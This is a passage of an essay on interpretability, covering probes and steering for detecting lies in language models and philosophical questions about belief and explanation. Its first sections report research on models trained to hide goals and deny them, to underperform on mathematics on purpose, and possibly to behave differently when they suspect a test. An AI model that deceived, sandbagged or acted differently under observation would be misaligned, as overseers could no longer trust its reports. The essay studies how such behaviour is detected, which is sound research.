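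Hollinsworth and colleagues also detected lies without probes, by asking each model whether it had responded truthfully and comparing the probabilities it gave to an answer that admitted lying and one that denied it. This simple measure had a median AUROC of 0.913. A model can therefore write a denial while its output probabilities still distinguish lies from honest replies.

One of the eight models promotes Bird Labs, a fictional cloud provider, to business customers and denies doing so. With free users, it behaves like the original model. The probe flagged 94 per cent of its false denials to business customers, but only 2 per cent of its denials of the same goal to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona it adopts with free users might "believe" it has no such goal. Another model underperforms on mathematics, and the probe barely detected its denials until the conversation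 included an example of it underperforming. The researchers give evidence that the model did not believe it had the goal until then.

These readings may be right, but they are hard to test. If a probe misses a denial, the probe may have failed or the model may not have been lying, and only independent evidence about the model's belief can show which. Cooney and colleagues point out that getting such evidence is itself a kind of lie detection, so researchers can only test detectors on lies they already know how to detect in some other setting.

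All the probe results since Marks and Tegmark are correlational. They support the claim that a model's activations differ when it lies. None of these experiments changed the states that the probes read, so the results do not show that those states affected what the models wrote.

### Role-play and other confounders

Role-play makes it harder to say what a probe is detecting. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) instructed three models to act as 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. They tested eight earlier probes on the resulting 8,916 responses. Many failed, especially when true and false answers appeared under the same character's instructions, so that the probe could not rely on the instructions to tell them apart.

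To find out why, they built tests in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In one, a user asks for 7 + 6 and wants the answer in square brackets. The model's reply is either "(13)", which is true but disobeys the instruction, or "[11]", which is false but obeys it. In other tests, truth conflicts with how probable the reply was or with what a character privately believes. Each of the eight probes failed at least one test. In its survey of earlier work, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* describes a similar weakness in probes trained on pairs of instructions, which often flag fiction and role-play as deceptive.

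But von Klinski and colleagues also trained a simple new probe that passed all three tests. Its training data used elementary facts and included answers that conflict with instructions, so the true answer was not always the obedient one. This suggests that poor training data caused many of the failures, not that models have nothing for a probe to find.

A probe that passes these tests may still not be an honesty probe. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. They chose this definition for safety, since a false statement can harm users whether or not the model was playing a part. By the same standard, an actor playing Macbeth lies when he says he sees a dagger. A probe based on this definition detects departures from the assistant's usual answers, which might be more useful than detecting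 lies but is a different task.

### Steering a model towards honesty

Researchers can test whether a pattern in a model's activations has a causal influence on honesty by adding the pattern and seeing whether the model's replies become more honest. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) took their pattern from 50 scenarios about admitting failures. In one kind of scenario, the instructions tell the model that it missed a security flaw while reviewing code, and the person affected then asks about the review. The instructions have two versions that differ only in the last line, which tells the model either to report truthfully or to deflect.

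A classifier trained on the two sets of replies gives a direction in the activations and a boundary m between honest and dishonest values. For each new token, the researchers measure how far its activations lie along this direction (ρ). If ρ is above m, they leave the activations unchanged. Otherwise, one method moves ρ to a target typical of honest replies, and another reflects it across the boundary to 2m − ρ. For example, if m is 1 and the target is 4, the first method moves a ρ of −1 to 4, and the second moves it to 3.

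On Llama-3.3-70B, the two methods raised the MASK honesty score from 53.6 per cent to 81.2 and 75.5 per cent. In a game where two impostors try to deceive the rest of the crew, using the methods to steer only the impostors raised the crew's share of wins from 49 per cent to 95 and 80 per cent. The same direction also made a model more honest after further training on risky financial advice had made it less honest.

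This is strong evidence that the direction influences whether replies are honest, but weaker evidence that it represents honesty. On Llama, activations for ordinary text unrelated to honesty often fell near or below the boundary, so the method treated them as dishonest. The first method also made the model less capable. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that the effect of steering varies with the concept, the wording of the prompt and the layer.

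The results also do not show that this direction normally makes the model honest. When Ren and colleagues added an instruction to be honest and truthful, Llama-2-7B's honesty score rose by 12.2 percentage points, while changing its internal representations raised it by 6.6. The instruction could not have caused the model's honesty before they added it, so an intervention can raise honesty without being its usual cause.

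### Are the test cases lies?

All this work needs examples that researchers can confidently label as honest or deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that too few exist. They compare a poker player, who bluffs because of what he expects his opponent to think, with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may have learned only that whining opens the door. One could test this by checking whether it gives up when its owner is plainly sceptical. Many deceptive outputs could be reflexes like this, and researchers cannot tell which ones are from a single transcript.

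Role-play affects the labels as well as the probes. One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret agent guarding documents under the White House after a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that all was well, but it also wrote "I snap to attention" and described its own masklike face. MASK would label the reply dishonest, but the model seems to have been writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini to guess the job of each prompt's author, it often guessed an AI safety researcher for MASK prompts but rarely for prompts from real applications.

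A prompt may also change what a model believes. After Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it continued to claim to be Qwen under ordinary questioning. For most MASK roles, by contrast, telling Gemini to stop role-playing nearly always made it drop the role. If the prompt did change Gemini's belief about what it was, its claim to be Qwen was a mistake rather than a lie.

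Models may also suspect that a conversation is a test. When Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would be likely to see various MASK prompts in real use, the larger and newer models generally found most of the prompts unrealistic. Asking the question may have prompted the doubt, but if models have such suspicions without being asked, the suspicions could distort results in either direction. A model might say something false because it thinks no real person will be misled, or report a mistake only because it thinks someone is checking.

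Hollinsworth and colleagues try to avoid questions about intent by detecting only *knowing falsehoods*, statements that the model believes to be false. Smith and colleagues think this makes examples easier to find but leaves the problem of determining what the model believes. Researchers can also study models that act as well as talk. If a model deletes a file and then reports that it did not, its action and the record of it are evidence of what it knew. The French translations similarly reveal the assumption about gender without a direct question.

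Researchers can also vary a model's suspicion of being tested by making a conversation look more or less like a test, then see whether the reports change. None of these replies makes labelling easy, but together they suggest that the problem is more a lack of good experiments than an impossibility.

### When a state counts as a belief

Researchers use different criteria for attributing beliefs to models. MASK uses consistent answers to neutral questions. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept any of three kinds of evidence: clear evidence in the conversation, such as a search result; a consistent answer once they remove the pressure to say otherwise; or training in which the model could have done well only by treating something as true. These are reasonable ways to label examples, but none identifies an internal state that is the belief.

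Herrmann and Levinstein (2025) proposed four requirements for a belief-like internal state. It should be accurate about matters the model is in a position to know. It should be coherent, so that the model does not represent both a statement and its denial as true. It should be uniform, working in much the same way across subjects such as arithmetic and history. Finally, the model should use it. They treat these requirements as matters of degree, so a state can be more or less like a belief.

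By their criteria, the early truth probes did well on accuracy but fell short on uniformity. Marks and Tegmark's interventions addressed use, or whether the model uses the states a probe detects. The probes for hidden goals detect differences that fit what the models probably believe, but nobody has yet shown that the models use the states these probes detect.

### Explaining by beliefs and aims

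People usually explain an honest statement without mentioning mechanisms. "She told him because she thought he had a right to know" cites a belief and implies an aim. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that such explanations work by treating a system as a rational agent and predicting what it will do. Someone playing against a chess computer can often predict its move by assuming it wants to win and knows the rules, without knowing anything about its circuits. On Dennett's view, a system has beliefs if this strategy predicts its behaviour reliably.

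If he is right, an explanation by beliefs and aims could be correct even if no internal state corresponds to either. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often makes discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside so that another can attack. An opponent could benefit from expecting this, although the program only searches through possible moves and has no component for discovered attacks. A model's deception might be similar, in which case a probe could fail to find anything its lies have in common, even though "it is trying to mislead the user" predicted them well.

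The stance is harder to apply to language models than to animals. A biologist who knows that a dog is hungry can work out from its behaviour where it thinks the food is. Smith and colleagues point out that people are often unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its goals, so many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour. In a plain conversation, the model also does nothing except write, so there may be no action to show which of two conflicting statements it believed.

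Donald Davidson's account gives internal evidence a larger role. In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", he observed that a person can have a reason for doing something and do it, but not for that reason. A man who thinks that exercise is good for him may cycle to work only because his car has broken down. Davidson argued that a reason explains an action only if it caused the action. Similarly, a model may register an error and also tend to apologise whenever a user complains. If it admits the error, researchers would have to intervene to learn which of these led to the admission.

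Davidson later complicated this with the example of a climber who is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight. The climber knows he could do this by letting go, and the thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the other man's fall, but he did not loosen his grip in order to be rid of the weight. Explaining an action by the reasons that caused it therefore requires showing how they caused it.

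David Chalmers (2025), in "Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence", asks interpretability researchers to recover beliefs and aims directly. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as the claim that 36 + 59 is 85, and a system can believe it, doubt it, suppose it or want it to be true. Philosophers call these states *propositional attitudes*. Chalmers proposes "thought logging", recording a system's relevant attitudes over time, as a central challenge.

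This is harder than finding features. Williams and colleagues explain that talking about "features" obscures the difference between representing an object or property and representing a whole proposition. A feature for arithmetic mistakes might be active when the model has found an error, when the user has mentioned one, or when the model is writing a story about an accountant who makes one. Only the first case would help explain why the model's report was honest.

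A thought log would also show how the two forms of explanation are related. If researchers found states that function as beliefs and aims, and showed that these states caused a statement in the right way, an explanation that cites those beliefs and aims would describe the mechanism more abstractly. If they found no such states, Dennett's kind of explanation might still predict what the model says, but the model's activations would provide little evidence for it.

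### A model admits a mistake

Suppose a model answers 85 to 36 + 59. The user asks whether that is right, and the model writes that it made a mistake. Researchers find a feature that was active during this reply, and switching it off lowers the probability of the admission from 0.9 to 0.3.

This is evidence of causal influence, and it helps to explain why the model admitted a mistake. It does not yet explain why the admission was honest, because the feature could be a general readiness to apologise. To find out, the researchers could vary whether the answer was wrong and whether the user sounds doubtful:

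| What the feature responds to | Wrong answer, neutral user | Wrong answer, doubtful user | Right answer, neutral user | Right answer, doubtful user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The error | Admits | Admits | Stands by it | Stands by it |
| The user's doubt | Stands by it | Admits | Stands by it | Admits |
| Any question about an answer | Admits | Admits | Admits | Admits |

Testing only wrong answers could not distinguish a feature that responds to the error from a general readiness to apologise, because the model would admit a mistake in either case.

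If the feature responds to the error, the researchers still have to show that it works like a belief by Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, especially uniformity and use. The source of the information would also matter. In Herbster and colleagues' scenarios, the model gets the information about its failure from the instructions, so those experiments concern what a model does with such information, not how it detects its own errors.

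Showing what the model aims at when it admits a mistake takes separate evidence. It might register the mistake and admit it only because it expects the admission to please the user. To test this, the researchers could add a reason to conceal the mistake, as MASK does, or have the user say that they hope the answer is right. If the model then stands by 85 while the state that registers the error stays active, the wish to please explains the first admission better than honesty does. The researchers would also have to rule out role-play.

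Even a state that registers the error could cause the admission in the wrong way, like the climber's thought. It might disrupt the model's processing so that the model falls back on a stock apology that happens to include an admission. To rule this out, the researchers would trace the path from the state to the words and check that changing which error the model registers changes which error it reports. For example, if the model registers an error in the last digit, it should not report one in the tens.

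Given all this, the researchers could say that the model admitted its mistake because it thought its answer was wrong and aimed to tell the user the truth. That would explain one honest report, but not why the model is honest in general or why training made it so.

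## Where the comparison with calculators and programs breaks down

The designer of Thomas Nagel's calculator chose an algorithm and built a circuit to carry it out, and an engineer who knows both can explain the calculator's right answers. If trained networks are enough like calculators, a researcher who recovers a network's algorithm can explain its right answers in the same way.

The comparison has a lot in its favour. Networks are deterministic, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi note, and researchers can read or alter any activation. Chris Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, goes further and compares a network to a compiled program. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, credits Olah with one of the first systematic attempts to open the black box. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler translates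 it into a file of instructions for the machine. Olah matches the parts roughly like this:

| Ordinary program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Compiled file | Weights |
| Processor that runs the file | Architecture, the arrangement of layers and units |
| Contents of memory | Activations |
| Variable | Neuron, or a direction across several neurons |

A compiled file usually lacks the names and comments that made the source code readable, but engineers can often still work out what it does. They can't try every possible input, and they don't need to, because the instructions are a finite description of what the program will do with any input. A network's weights are also a finite description of what it will do, so Olah hopes that researchers can learn to read them.

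### No source code to recover

In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah points out that training has no step like writing source code. Programmers turn a goal into source code and then compile it, while training turns a goal directly into weights. So an interpretability researcher, unlike an engineer taking apart a compiled file, may be looking for something that never existed.

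When an algorithm and a device disagree, the fault can lie with either one. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him, writing down what he buys. If the man's purchases differ from his shopping list, he has made a mistake in his shopping. If they differ from the detective's list, the detective has recorded them wrongly. A calculator's algorithm is like the shopping list, while an algorithm that researchers propose for a trained network is like the detective's. So where the cosine formula for modular addition doesn't exactly match the network's scores, the shortcoming is in the formula, not the network.

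Some networks do start from a written program. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a small language suited to what transformers can do. One program sorts numbers by counting how many others are smaller than each. In the list 7, 2, 5, two numbers are smaller than 7, so 7 goes in third place. A network compiled from this program fits Olah's comparison almost perfectly.

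Lindner and colleagues then used training to compress the sorting network's activations into fewer dimensions, penalizing departures from the original layers' outputs. The compressed network still sorted almost perfectly, but the average similarity between its layers' outputs and the original's was only about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. The original used a separate dimension for each position in the list, while the compressed network seemed to represent position with a single number. "Count the smaller numbers, then move each one" may still describe the compressed network, but the program's more detailed labels no longer do.

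In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) rewrote small trained transformers as very long programs, deleted whatever made little difference to the output, and replaced learned operations with simple ones where they could. The program for one network, which finds the most frequent character in a string, shrank from 16,201,616 lines to three. It tallies the characters and picks the one with the highest tally. This is close to source code, but Huang and colleagues accepted any program that gave the network's answers on at least 90 per cent of inputs, a standard nobody would accept from a compiler.

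### Parts with several roles

Most bytes in a computer's memory stand for one thing at a time, which makes it easier to divide the memory into variables. In a network, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One likely reason is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions.

Suppose a layer has only two activations but needs to represent whether a text is French, whether it is legal and whether it rhymes. It can give these features three directions spaced evenly around a circle: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The next layer scores a feature by multiplying the activations by the feature's two numbers and adding the results. For a French text that is neither legal nor rhyming, "French" scores 1 and the other two score −0.5, which a unit can remove by replacing negative totals with zero.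 For a French legal text that doesn't rhyme, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and "French" and "legal" each score only about 0.5. So the method works well if the features rarely occur together. But the first activation depends on all three features, so it doesn't stand for any one of them.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) notes that a single weight in an ordinary network can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. A chip's adding circuit, by contrast, does the same job in every program that uses it.

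Even so, parts with fixed jobs do not make a device easy to understand from its activity. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. They simulated all 3,510 of its transistors as it started up three video games, and removed transistors one at a time. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 mattered to some games but not others. Those that only one game needed carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that the game happened to use during the test, so it would be a mistake to call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors".

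Other methods did little better. The activity of some transistors closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. A statistical summary of the whole chip's activity revealed its clock and the signal for reading or writing memory, which are real but minor parts of how the chip works. None of the methods revealed that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and sends numbers to an arithmetic unit built from one-bit adders, which is what engineering students learn.

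The chip had a clear organisation that these methods missed, so failing to find one in a network is weak evidence that the network has none. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that starting a game uses many operations at once, and they think removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation. Researchers who study a language model only on sums come closer to that condition, and patching can test more specific claims than removal can.

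Another approach is to train networks that are more like chips. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. The circuits for 20 simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. For example, one model closes a piece of quoted text using a circuit with nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, another tells single from double, and an attention head then carries the type of mark to the end of the text.

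The comparison fits these sparse models much better, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues doubt that they will ever match the strongest models. Ordinary models may contain similar circuits in a more tangled form. In one early test, the researchers altered a sparse model's representation of the quotation mark and translated the change into an ordinary model's activations. This made the ordinary model much more likely to write the other mark.

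### Errors without malfunctions

When a calculator gives a wrong answer, we look for a fault by comparing the device with its design. In 1994, Intel's Pentium processors turned out to get some divisions wrong because five entries were missing from a table inside the chip. Each chip worked as its layout required, but the layout departed from the method the engineers had chosen.

A calculator can also give a wrong answer even when it is working as designed. On many simple calculators, 1 ÷ 3 × 3 gives 0.9999999, because they are designed to keep only a limited number of digits. So we can judge a calculator against its design or against arithmetic, and designers try to make the two agree as far as they can. A trained network has no design of this kind. When GPT-J gets a sum wrong, no part of it is broken, and the computer has carried out every multiplication correctly with the weights it was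 given.

This happens in one of Gao and colleagues' circuits, which determines whether the model ends a Python list with one closing bracket or, for a nested list, two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a later head compares that average with a threshold for using two brackets. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, a nested list with two open brackets has an average of 0.2 and a flat list with one has 0.1, so the model closes both correctly. After twenty tokens, the nested list's average has fallen to 0.1, so the model wrongly closes it with one bracket.

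These numbers are made up, but the researchers predicted the error from the circuit and then found it in the full model and in ordinary models of similar ability. They also made the sparse model wrongly write two brackets after a flat list by putting unmatched open brackets in a comment above it. The mechanism is the same whether the answer is right or wrong, and an answer is an error only because it breaks the rules of Python.

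Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt conditions for representation that might locate an error inside a network. Activations represent a property only if they carry information about it, the model uses that information, and the activations can misrepresent the property. By this test, one could say that the low average misrepresents a nested list as flat, or that it correctly represents how common open brackets are, which the model uses as a rough guide to nesting. The circuit diagram fits both descriptions. Choosing between them requires a reason to think that the average is there to track nesting. If there is such a reason, it probably comes from training.

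When a model uses an unfamiliar method, its errors can look like slips in a familiar one. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked leading models of 2025 to add pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Two kinds of mistake accounted for 92.4 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9 per cent of GPT-5's. In the first, the model shifts a number sideways, so that its answer to 555555 + 123456 begins like the answer to 5555550 + 123456. In the second, it carries when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when a column adds up to 10.

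A model that estimates the carry and rounds it, as Qwen3-4B seems to, would make errors in the same places as a pupil doing column addition, without using the school method. GPT-5 also did better when the numbers' length was a multiple of three, probably because it reads digits in groups of three. Bie and colleagues found that carrying errors happened largely independently of one another. If each risky carry fails 2 per cent of the time, a sum with ten of them is correct about 82 per cent of the time (0.98^10). Treating the errors as independent describes them well, but saying that a model "failed to carry" still compares it with a procedure that nobody gave it.

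Dishonesty is even less like a malfunction. When researchers train a model to hide a goal and it denies having one, it is doing what they trained it to do.

### Longer sums than any in training

Column addition works for numbers of any length. An eight-digit calculator has a limit, but an engineer can raise it by adding more copies of the same circuit. Learned methods often do not extend this way. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) describes a small model trained on every sum of two two-digit numbers. These sums include all 200 cases that can arise in a column (100 pairs of digits, each with or without a carry), but the model still failed on three-digit numbers.

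Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, found similar failures in larger models they had trained on addition. The table gives the percentage of completely correct answers.

| Model | Longest numbers in training | Within that length | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 99% | 14% | 2% |
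| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B with labelled columns | 20 digits | 92% | 73% | 34% |

The labels in the last row mark which column each digit belongs to, but not how to add or carry. Stating the rule was not enough either. Given a step-by-step procedure for addition, Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but it followed the steps correctly in only 24 of those 90. With 35-digit sums, it got only 39 of 100 right.

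Some learned methods extend to longer inputs. Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs shorter than 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. Networks for eight algorithmic tasks worked on the longer inputs, and the researchers could reduce all of these to short programs. Networks for three other tasks failed on the longer inputs, and the researchers could not reduce them in this way. The link is imperfect, because networks for 14 of 17 simple artificial languages also worked on longer inputs but the researchers could reduce only nine of those 14 to short programs. Still, the results suggest that the comparison with a program holds for some networks and not for others, and that behaviour on longer inputs is a useful sign of whether it does.

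### Plus and quus

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke asks what makes it true that a person is adding at all. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You say 125. A sceptic replies that you should have said 5, because by "plus" you have always meant another function, *quus*:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

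x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum you have done so far fits both functions. The sceptic accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125 and asks what fact about you shows that you meant plus.

Barman and colleagues compare a model's training examples to the sums you have done in the past. The small model's two-digit training examples fit addition, but they also fit countless functions that give different answers for three-digit numbers, and the model learned one of those.

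With a machine, we can easily remove at least some of the doubt by typing in 68 + 57 or checking whether any part of the circuit compares the numbers with 57. In *Can Calculators Add?*, a post on the blog Conscience and Consciousness, the philosopher Philip Goff (2021) considers a case where neither test seems to help. He argues that if a calculator cannot handle numbers above 100, there is no fact about whether it computes plus or a version of quus that differs from plus only above 100. Every calculator has some such limit, and so does every brain. Since Goff is sure that he really does add, he concludes that mathematical thought is more than the physical working of the brain.

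A reader, Alex Popescu, replied that engineers know the calculator's mechanism as well as its outputs, and that the mechanism shows it is adding. This seems right up to a point. If a circuit repeats the same one-bit adder for every digit, the natural way to extend it is with more of these adders, and the longer circuit would still add. But calling that extension natural is our judgement, and nothing in the existing circuit requires it.

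### What the designer settles

Kripke himself raised another difficulty with machines, which is that they break down. If a loose contact makes a calculator show 5 for 68 + 57, it could be a faulty adding machine or a quus machine that works correctly. Kripke held that the physical facts cannot determine which it is, because a malfunction is a departure from the program the designer intended, and a designer could even have wanted the contact to be loose.

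A real calculator's design determines which answers are correct. The design specifies addition and a closed contact, so 5 is a wrong answer, caused by the loose contact. A sceptic can still ask what the designer meant by "addition". Kripke's answer, as Barman and colleagues summarise it, is that a community sets the standard for right answers through its practice of correcting its members. This moves the problem from calculators to people without eliminating it, but an engineer with a faulty calculator needs no further answer.

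Trained networks also have developers with intentions. Whoever trained the small model on two-digit sums wanted it to add, and can fairly call its three-digit answers wrong. But that intention covered only the examples and the results. No design specifies what any particular weight should be, so nobody can identify one as faulty the way they could identify a loose contact in a calculator. Developers' intention that the model add correctly is weaker still for a general language model, because pre-training rewards it for predicting text, including text with wrong sums. Some developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and a lie can fall short of those, but the documents don't specify the mechanism that should produce the behaviour.

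This matters less for arithmetic than it may seem to. The question "36 + 59" comes from a person who uses "+" in the ordinary way, so 85 is wrong whatever function the network computes. To explain why the network's answers are right, a researcher has to show that its mechanism gives the sum over a stated range of inputs, but not what it would do with arbitrarily large numbers. The network that adds modulo 113 has only 12,769 possible inputs, so an explanation that covers them all leaves none on which plus and some version of quus could differ.

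No such complete list exists for honesty. A model that reports its mistakes in tests may do so only when a conversation looks like a test. Examining the model's internals can help, because a state that detects tests and controls whether the model reports its mistakes would be like a part in the calculator that checks for 57. But showing that a large network has no such state is much harder than showing that a small circuit has no such part, especially if superposition spreads the state across many neurons.

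### Are there short explanations to find?

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that the search for mechanisms has been a mistake. They note that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte. They add that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, the model could probably have been far smaller. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for recognising a pedestrian in a picture, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

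Ayonrinde and Jaburi express the opposite hope in their *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*. Under the strong version, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems, and under the weak version, most of it. The principle would be false if models relied heavily on what they call *alien concepts*, which no amount of effort or translation could make clear to a person. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue for the principle or define the class of systems. They present it as a conjecture and hold that interpretability research depends on at least the weak version.

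The two sides disagree less about the length of explanations than it first appears. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow people plenty of time, memory aids and other tools. Olah warns against expecting short explanations, and compares the task to taking apart something as large as an operating system, which engineers do a piece at a time. The argument from terabytes is a reason to doubt that a paragraph could explain a whole model, but it doesn't show that each behaviour needs a long explanation. An account of how a model adds can leave out all the information it stores about French history.

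Hendrycks and Hiscott argue more convincingly that a summary keeps the main pattern and drops the exceptions, which are often the dangerous cases. They cite a study of DeepMind's Chinchilla model in which researchers spent months finding the components behind one task, but those components did worse when the format changed slightly. The many narrow rules that Llama3-8B uses for arithmetic also suggest that a simple account could leave a lot out.

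The bracket circuit is evidence for the comparison, because a short description of it predicted a rare failure that ordinary testing could easily have missed. But the task was simple, the model was small and trained to be easy to understand, and the researchers spent about a day interpreting each circuit. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that can't be described simply.

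Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to work from the top down, starting with patterns across many neurons, much as meteorologists study weather systems rather than molecules. Researchers have already used such patterns to make models more honest. A pattern could also explain a model's behaviour, just as temperature can explain why a flask cracked, provided that the model relies on the pattern when researchers haven't inserted it.

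## Training as part of the explanation

A calculator gives right answers partly because a designer wanted it to add. Training is the obvious counterpart to the designer in a network, because it set the weights, but it has no intentions of its own. It may explain why the weights have the values they do without setting any standard for what the network is supposed to do.

### Triggering causes and structuring causes

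The philosopher Fred Dretske distinguished two kinds of cause in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, illustrates them with the thermostat in his house, which turns on the heater when the temperature drops below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The drop is the *triggering cause*. It explains why the heater came on at that moment, but not why the thermostat turns on the heater rather than the washing machine. The thermostat does that because somebody once wired it to the heater, and that wiring is the *structuring cause*.

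In Dretske's scheme, an internal state C causes a movement M. A triggering cause of M brings about C, while a structuring cause explains why C causes M and not something else. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, C could be the feature for sums ending in 5, and M the higher scores the model gives to numbers ending in 5. The prompt "36 + 59" triggers the feature. The weights connect the feature to the scores, and training produced those weights, so training is the structuring cause. Tracing the path from the prompt to "95" shows how the feature is connected to the scores, but not how that connection came to exist.

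Dretske sometimes treated present conditions as structuring causes. In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004), he gives the example of a computer mouse, in which moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement and the structuring causes are the computer's hardware and programming. These are like a network's weights, whereas wiring the thermostat is a past event, like training. Anyone who knows the mechanism already knows the weights, so only the past event, training, can add to the explanation.

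Dretske wanted to show how beliefs can explain behaviour. A state *indicates* a condition if, in normal circumstances, it occurs only when the condition holds, as a ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door. Learning can connect a state to a movement because of what the state indicates. The state then has the function of indicating that condition, and on Dretske's account it is a belief. If training connected a state to the words "that was a mistake" because the state occurred when the model's answer was wrong, the state would have the function of indicating mistakes.

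Ludwig objects that this function can't explain why the state came to cause the words, because the state acquires the function only once it causes them. Instead, the connection formed because the state previously indicated mistakes. This objection seems right, but it barely weakens explanations of networks by their training, because developers can record what happened during training and cite it directly, without mentioning functions.

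His other main objection is that a belief has no fixed effect. A man who thinks you have insulted him may hit you, plot against you or do nothing, depending on what else he believes and wants. A model that registers a mistake might admit it, quietly correct it or hide it. Ludwig doubts that simple reinforcement could shape a state to play such a flexible role. Network training is less simple than the learning he has in mind. The algorithm calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the final error, given all the other weights, so it can adjust a state to suit several later uses at once. This doesn't settle whether any model has a state with the role of a belief.

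### Functions without a designer

In 1976, the philosopher Larry Wright proposed a definition of "function" meant to cover both artefacts and organs. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives it, the function of X is Z if and only if Z is a result of X's being there, and X is there because it results in Z.

The definition is too broad. Suppose a man grips an electrified pole and the current stops him from letting go. His grip lets the current run through him, and the current keeps him gripping, but nobody would say that the function of his grip is to let the current through. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, among others, therefore define functions by selection. On their account, a heart's function is whatever past hearts did that led natural selection to favour them. Hearts were favoured for pumping blood, not for making a thumping noise,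 because only the pumping helped animals survive and reproduce. A damaged heart that can't pump still has that function, so the theory allows for malfunctions.

It isn't obvious that training selects anything in this sense. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, give the basic rule for changing the weights:

new weights = old weights − η × slope of the error

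The slope measures how fast the error rises as each weight increases, and η sets the size of the step. For example, a network might have a single weight w that multiplies its input. If the input is 2 and the right answer is 6, the squared error is (2w − 6)². When w is 1, the output is 2 and the slope is −16. With η at 0.05, the update raises w to 1.8 and the output to 3.6. This update involves no selection among competing weights and no reproduction.

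One reply is Justin Garson's argument that selection should include cases where some things persist and others don't, even if none of them reproduce. He wanted to cover connections between neurons in a brain, but the idea extends to weights, which training keeps or changes according to their effect on the error. Reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rewards a model's better attempts, is closer to ordinary selection. In *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026), for example, each training step used 16 attempts at each of 32 prompts. The training method makes a model more likely to produce attempts like those that scored above the average for their prompt.

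Beckmann and Queloz report an argument by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière that training gives a network's internal states functions, because it is selection through learning. If a state's function is to represent something, it is an error for that state to be active for anything else. Beckmann and Queloz's main example is a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures. When researchers forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it replied that it was the bridge. On Mollo and Millière's view, the feature's activation was an error as well as unusual, because it misrepresented the subject of the conversation.

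Their argument is relevant to the circuit that closes Python lists. On a long nested list, the circuit computes a low average, which could be either an error or a correct measure of how common open brackets are. Training provides a standard for judging the output, because the model was penalised whenever its prediction differed from the bracket in the real code. It is less clear that training provides a standard for judging the average.

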